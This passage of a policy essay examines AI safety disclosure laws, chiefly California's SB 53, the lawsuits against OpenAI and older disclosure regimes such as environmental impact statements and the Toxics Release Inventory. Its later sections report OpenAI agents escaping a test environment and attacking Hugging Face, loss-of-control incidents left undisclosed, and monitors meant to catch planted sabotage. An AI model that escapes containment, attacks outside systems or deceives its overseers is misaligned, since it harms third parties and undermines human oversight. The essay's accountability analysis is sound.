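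But GovAI's researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The 2023 policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The researchers concluded that admitting the limits of a commitment is better than maintaining one that the company won't follow. They would have liked more unconditional promises in return, such as a minimum number of staff working on the safety goals.

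The old policy seems to have worked best when its requirements were difficult but manageable. Anthropic built the filters, but it gave up the commitment to pause when its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and when pausing could have meant falling far behind. OpenAI kept its rule through its first test, but that test involved only a partial pause of two weeks. It doesn't disprove Karnofsky's doubt that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

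### Half a century of environmental impact statements

The American government has required written statements about dangerous projects for much longer. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, a federal agency must write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. The statement must describe the likely damage, including any that can't be avoided, and compare the project with the alternatives. The agency usually publishes a draft, invites comments, and responds to them in the final version before it decides.

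The agency doesn't have to choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington state argued that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the damage before it could issue a permit. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that the Act forbids "uninformed" decisions rather than "unwise" ones. It added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if this meant losing the area's entire mule deer herd, as long as it had followed the procedure.

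The ski resort was never built, but the statement may not have been the reason. Opponents fought the development for many years and on other grounds, including its use of water. Even with a public record and a Supreme Court case, it is hard to say how much the statement mattered.

Some officials have credited the process with changing a decision. In 1992, the energy secretary, James Watkins, told Congress that he thanked God for the Act. His department had been under pressure to choose a technology for producing tritium, an ingredient of nuclear weapons, and he believed the environmental review had saved it from making the wrong choice. The Act had slowed him down, so he had little reason to praise it, which makes his testimony stronger evidence than praise from the people who administer it.

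In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. He argued that environmental impact statements influenced these agencies through the specialists hired to write them, who could press for changes from the inside. Colleagues had more reason to listen to them when outside groups were ready to criticise a weak analysis or challenge it in court. An AI company that gave the job to a junior employee with no allies might produce a good statement without changing the project.

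The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, reviewed its first 25 years in 1997. It found that the Act had made agencies consider the consequences of their projects more carefully. It also found that agencies often started the process too late for it to be fully effective, and that some treated the document as an end in itself. Some tried to make their statements "litigation-proof", which made them longer and more expensive but not necessarily better.

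The Act also changes projects whose agencies never write a full statement. An agency can often avoid one by redesigning a project until it no longer expects significant damage, and then publishing a much shorter assessment. *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), by the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen, describes this as an important and partly beneficial effect, because agencies reduce the harm to avoid the paperwork. Karkkainen's main complaint was that agencies rarely checked later whether the damage had stayed as small as they predicted. A hazard threshold for AI safety statements could likewise lead developers to make a project less dangerous so that they don't have to write a full statement.

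## Does publishing a statement let outsiders hold builders to it?

Publishing a safety statement can put outside pressure on builders only if someone reads it, finds out whether the builders are doing what they promised, and penalizes them if they aren't. The penalty could be a fine, a lost customer or an embarrassing news story.

One weak step can make the whole process ineffective. Suppose that when a company breaks a promise, there is an 80% chance that a capable outsider has read the promise, a 30% chance that this reader discovers the breach, and a 25% chance that the discovery has consequences for the company. Only 6% of broken promises would then have consequences. Ensuring that a capable outsider reads every promise would raise this to just 7.5%, while doubling the chance of discovery would raise it to 12%.

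Reading a published statement is probably the easiest step, because one careful reader can be enough. Ryan Greenblatt noticed when Anthropic loosened its security requirement in 2025, and could tell everyone else. Government lawyers read these documents too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, "based on facts already in the public record". They also asked it to preserve its internal documents, presumably because they expected to need more than the public record.

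### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, is meant to help with the other two steps. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, the Act covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, which are those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must:

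- Publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally, among other topics.
- Publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification.
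- Publish a report with each new model that summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved.
- Send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

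The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on how severe it is. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a smaller share for a bigger company. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A watchdog group that finds a violation can complain to him or to reporters, but it can't sue the company under the Act.

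Some dangerous projects fall outside these rules. Recursive's coding model, Flint, and the Arc Institute's DNA model, Evo 2, almost certainly needed far too little computing power to be covered. A startup trying to build self-improving AI might also have little revenue for years, so it could avoid most of the duties even if it trained a much larger model.

Outsiders also can't read everything the Act requires companies to write. The summaries about internal use and the reports of critical safety incidents are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Developers normally have to file an incident report within 15 days of discovering the incident. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on these incidents, but it will combine the incidents and leave out company names, so readers won't be able to compare a particular company's incidents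 with its promises.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four types require somebody to be hurt or a catastrophe to happen. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face may not fit any of the four types, although outsiders would want to know about an incident like that.

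Under the Act, staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation or a specific catastrophic danger, and the developer can't punish them for it. Other employees have only California's general whistleblower protections. A company that redacts a published document must describe the cuts and keep the full text for five years, which could help an investigator find out later what it removed.

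In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) writes that the Act is also meant to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. She concludes that California still needs to strengthen the groups that evaluate companies' claims and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Good evidence could make the Act worthwhile even if the state rarely fines anyone.

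Some companies wanted a law like this. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published less than three months before SB 53 became law, proposed requiring large developers to publish a framework, and a system card for each model. It also proposed that companies certify publicly that they were following their frameworks, and that lying about this be illegal. SB 53 bans such lies but doesn't require certification. Requiring it would have been better, because an executive who has to sign a certificate each year has a reason to ask the staff whether it is true.

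Anthropic argued that a law would also prevent companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. SB 53 only partly does this. A large developer can't abandon its framework, but it can weaken it if it publishes a justification.

Other governments have similar laws. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks and to report serious incidents, though much of this information goes to regulators instead of the public. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

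### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. The company promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model to one of three risk tiers for each danger, and each tier had its own safeguards.

As Forlini reported in September, the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without giving any of them a tier for any of the four dangers. The watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. It needed no inside information, because anyone could read the framework and check the system cards for the tiers.

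OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of how it manages serious risks. It said the newer document described how those existing practices fitted particular legal requirements.

This reply is reasonable for cyberattacks, since OpenAI had rated Astra Critical under the older framework, but it is much less convincing for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that danger, so OpenAI can't have done the missing assessment under another name.

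OpenAI had published some relevant evidence, such as the test it built from the July incident, but no tier. A tier would have shown which safeguards OpenAI had committed to using. Without one, outsiders could not check whether the company was using them.

The legal question depends partly on whether OpenAI assigned any tiers internally. If it never did, it may have failed to follow its own framework. If it did but kept them private, it may have failed to publish a proper summary of its assessments. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

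By early December there were no reports of a penalty over the missing tiers. The state took OpenAI to court in November, but that was over the Hugging Face attack. For the missing tiers, the first two steps worked quickly and with little effort, and the third had produced a critical news story.

### How the law could lead companies to promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that the law requires companies only to follow their own rules, and that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This gives companies an incentive to choose rules that are easy to follow.

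Suppose one company promises to test every model for loss of control each month, and misses one month in a year. Another promises to test its models "where appropriate", and does so once that year. The first company tests eleven times as often, but only it has clearly broken the law, so a sensible lawyer at either company would recommend the second promise.

OpenAI's tiers are a good example. California's SB 53 allows a framework to have several tiers but doesn't require it to, so the law didn't force OpenAI to make this promise. The four dangers match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which suggests OpenAI was writing partly for European regulators. OpenAI could now avoid the same accusation by assigning the tiers, or by deleting them and explaining why.

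Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document. OpenAI has separate preparedness and governance frameworks, and Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 while keeping its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary. Companies can have innocent reasons for this, since a legal document has to cover topics that their own policies might not. But a reader who finds a broken promise has to check which document it came from.

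Moving a promise out of its framework doesn't free a company completely, because the ban on misleading statements also applies elsewhere. A company could be breaking that ban if it wrote in a blog post that it had tested a model for loss of control when it hadn't. Promises about the future are harder to challenge, because a company can mean a promise when it makes it and change its mind later.

The most direct solution is for lawmakers to set a minimum, such as requiring every large developer to test for loss of control at stated intervals and publish the results. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, but a company can cover a topic by describing a very weak approach to it. Anthropic argued against detailed rules in its 2025 proposal because evaluation methods go out of date within months. That is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but a weaker reason not to require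 a company to choose a test, run it and report the results.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company that makes detailed promises has a commercial reason to want a stronger law, since a common minimum would bind its rivals too.

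### Taking safety claims to court

States can challenge a safety statement without an AI law, because they already have laws against deceiving consumers. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled people into thinking ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

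Much of the states' case is about harm to ordinary users. They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves. They also cite the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and argue that OpenAI could have foreseen both kinds of harm. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident.

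The attorneys general sued separately so that each could use their own state's consumer-fraud law, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Suing separately also gives the states eight chances to persuade a court, while OpenAI has to defend every case.

Consumer law lets the state test a company's published claim roughly as follows. The state first argues that the claim would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. If the case survives the company's first objections, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. A judge or jury then compares the claim with what the company knew and did. An ordinary reader can take only the first step, arguing that the claim is misleading.

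Whether outsiders can hold a company to a claim depends heavily on how the claim is worded. Courts generally excuse a company's vague praise of its own products, which lawyers call puffery, because reasonable people don't rely on it. But a statement that an outside laboratory tested a model before release is precise enough to be true or false.

Florida's suit, filed in June, shows how a state might attack a claim that falls in between. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of a line from OpenAI's page on parental controls, "Built with safety in mind", as News From The States describes. The complaint's first numbered paragraph is "Not so." OpenAI could reply that its engineers did have safety in mind, and that the phrase didn't promise anyone a particular result. Florida would then need evidence that parents reasonably took it to mean more.

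So consumer law, like SB 53, can reward vagueness. Its one advantage is that states can often also sue a company for leaving out something important. A company that advertises a model's safety while hiding a serious failure might lose even if every word it published was true.

The possible penalties are also larger. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation. That is a hundredth of the maximum under SB 53, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the total could reach $1 billion.

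Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work, and to ban self-improving models until the company can show that those models will act in line with human values. Courts may be reluctant to go that far under a law about deceptive sales, but if one did, outsiders would have the power to stop a project.

### The incidents the public didn't hear about

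California's suit against OpenAI shows how hard the second step can be. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, demanded documents from OpenAI in late September, and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, of which it had publicly disclosed 27.

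If these figures are right, someone who read everything OpenAI had published would have known about at most a third of the incidents. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI publishing only the more serious incidents or finding others after it wrote its public reports. But readers had no way to know the published list was so incomplete until a state investigation revealed it.

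The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of making a false claim about its testing. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs for weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has told the state that it learned of this only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

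That last detail is worrying for anyone who hopes to learn about a company's conduct from its own reports. Even an honest company can't report an attack by its agents if it fails to notice it. In this case the victim noticed, but if the agents had quietly sabotaged OpenAI's own research, there might have been no outsider able to notice.

California is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint's title cites these laws but not SB 53, though the state may rely on that Act elsewhere. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law, plus any profits from the alleged wrongdoing. The nuisance claim is useful because it covers harm to the community, including people who have never used ChatGPT or read anything OpenAI published.

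Even a state can struggle to get the facts. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations. A private watchdog could not have forced OpenAI to answer at all. METR has seen a good deal of Anthropic's internal workings, but only because Anthropic agreed to give it access.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

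In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting model parameters from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. Sixteen had signed by the following summer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all sixteen companies on public evidence that they had met them.

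OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model parameters, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. Some of these companies may have had excellent security without disclosing it, so the scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did.

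A company can publish more than its competitors and still have important problems that nobody outside knows about. OpenAI ranked first, but a year later ten states had sued it over the safety of its products or its testing. The ranking may still have been right, since OpenAI has far more users than most of the other companies and therefore more chances to be sued.

Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below it. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including only ten of the sixteen. The other six were ten months past the deadline, even though anyone could check whether they had published.

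The published frameworks were also weak, according to *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues. The paper graded all twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies specified how capable a model would have to be for them to pause development, which is the sort of condition outsiders would find easiest to enforce.

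The criteria are demanding, and a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. But together the two studies are discouraging, because Wang and colleagues found that companies often gave no evidence of keeping their promises, and Stelling and colleagues found that the promises left out a great deal. Both studies came out before SB 53 took effect, so they describe what companies did when almost nobody could penalise them. Repeating the studies in 2027 would be a good test of whether the law has helped.

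### Modern slavery statements

Disclosure laws in other fields are much older. Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement each year on what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains, but a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing.

An independent review for the government in 2019 estimated that about 40% of eligible companies weren't complying, though larger companies did better. When the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees British corporate reporting, looked at 100 listed companies in 2022, around one in ten had no statement. Only about a third of the statements it found were clear and easy to read.

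The main penalty is also hard to use. The home secretary can ask a court to order a company to publish, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collected thousands of the statements, found in 2021 that nobody had done this in the Act's first five years.

It is hard to tell whether the statements have reduced slavery. The number of possible victims referred to the British authorities rose from about 3,300 in 2015 to about 19,000 in 2024. But officials became better at recognising victims over that time, and many of the cases don't involve large companies' supply chains, so the rise doesn't show that the Act made things worse. A reader could learn from a company's statement that it trained 500 buyers and sent every supplier a questionnaire, and still not know whether anyone was making its shirts under threat of violence.

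### The Toxics Release Inventory

The United States took a different approach to toxic chemicals. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a smaller leak in West Virginia the next year sent more than a hundred to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that makes factories report every year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

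The law didn't require any factory to release less, but reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1995. Some companies reacted before the public had seen any figures. In 1988, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years.

There is also evidence that companies responded to pressure from investors. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose share prices fell the most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

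The fall in pollution was probably smaller than the reports suggest, and other environmental laws became stricter in the same years. Factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton later found that reported drops in some chemicals didn't match the readings from government air monitors. A factory also stops reporting a chemical if it uses less than a certain amount. Lori Bennear (2008) calculated that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

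The inventory seems to have achieved more than the slavery statements, more likely because of its content than because of better compliance. By early estimates, about a third of the factories that should have reported didn't, which isn't much better than the British figure. But the inventory's figures are easy to compare. When one factory reports 900 tonnes of a solvent and a similar one reports 300, a journalist can write about the difference in an afternoon, whereas it is hard to rank two companies by their commitment to ethical sourcing.

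The American law also had stronger enforcement, with fines of up to $25,000 a day in its early years, and it let citizens sue factories that failed to report.

| | Modern slavery statements | Toxics Release Inventory | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thing reported | Efforts | Quantities released | Policies and summaries of risk assessments |
| Easy to compare companies? | No | Yes | Mostly no |
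| Who can go to court | The home secretary | The government or citizens | The attorney general |
| Early failure to report | About 40% | About a third | Unknown |
| Apparent effect | Unclear | Large reported falls, partly real | Too early to tell |

### How far this carries over to AI

SB 53 is closer to the British law than to the American one. A framework mostly describes what a company intends to do, and each company chooses its own tests, so two risk summaries can be nearly impossible to compare. This suggests that AI laws should ask for more numbers. Some useful ones already exist inside companies:

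- how many times the company lost control of an agent
- what share of planted sabotage attempts its monitors caught
- how many conversations ran without the required filters
- how long it used each model internally before assessing the risks.

But numbers about AI are easier to misread than tonnes of solvent. Suppose one company finds 40 loss-of-control incidents with monitors that catch 80% of them, while another finds 10 with monitors that catch 5%. The first company probably had about 50 incidents and the second about 200, but a newspaper that printed only the number found would make the first look worse. Companies would also learn that better monitoring leads to worse headlines. A law would therefore have to require companies to publish the detection rate along with the count, and preferably have someone outside the company measure that rate.

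Companies could also argue over what counts as an incident. A tonne of solvent is the same everywhere, but one company might record an incident whenever an agent opens a forbidden file, and another only when an agent reaches the internet. Regulators would need a common definition and would have to revise it as agents learned to do new things. They could also check the figures against other records, as de Marchi and Hamilton did with air monitors. Victims' reports would be a good start, since Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack.

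The biggest difference is that the inventory measured the harm itself, or something close to it, because people living near a factory breathe what it releases. An AI company could have very few incidents for years and then cause a catastrophe with a new model, so an incident count can only be a warning sign. Readers won't be able to learn the chance of such a catastrophe from any published number. To judge the worst dangers, they will still need the company's reasoning, and someone with access to the company who can tell them whether to believe it.
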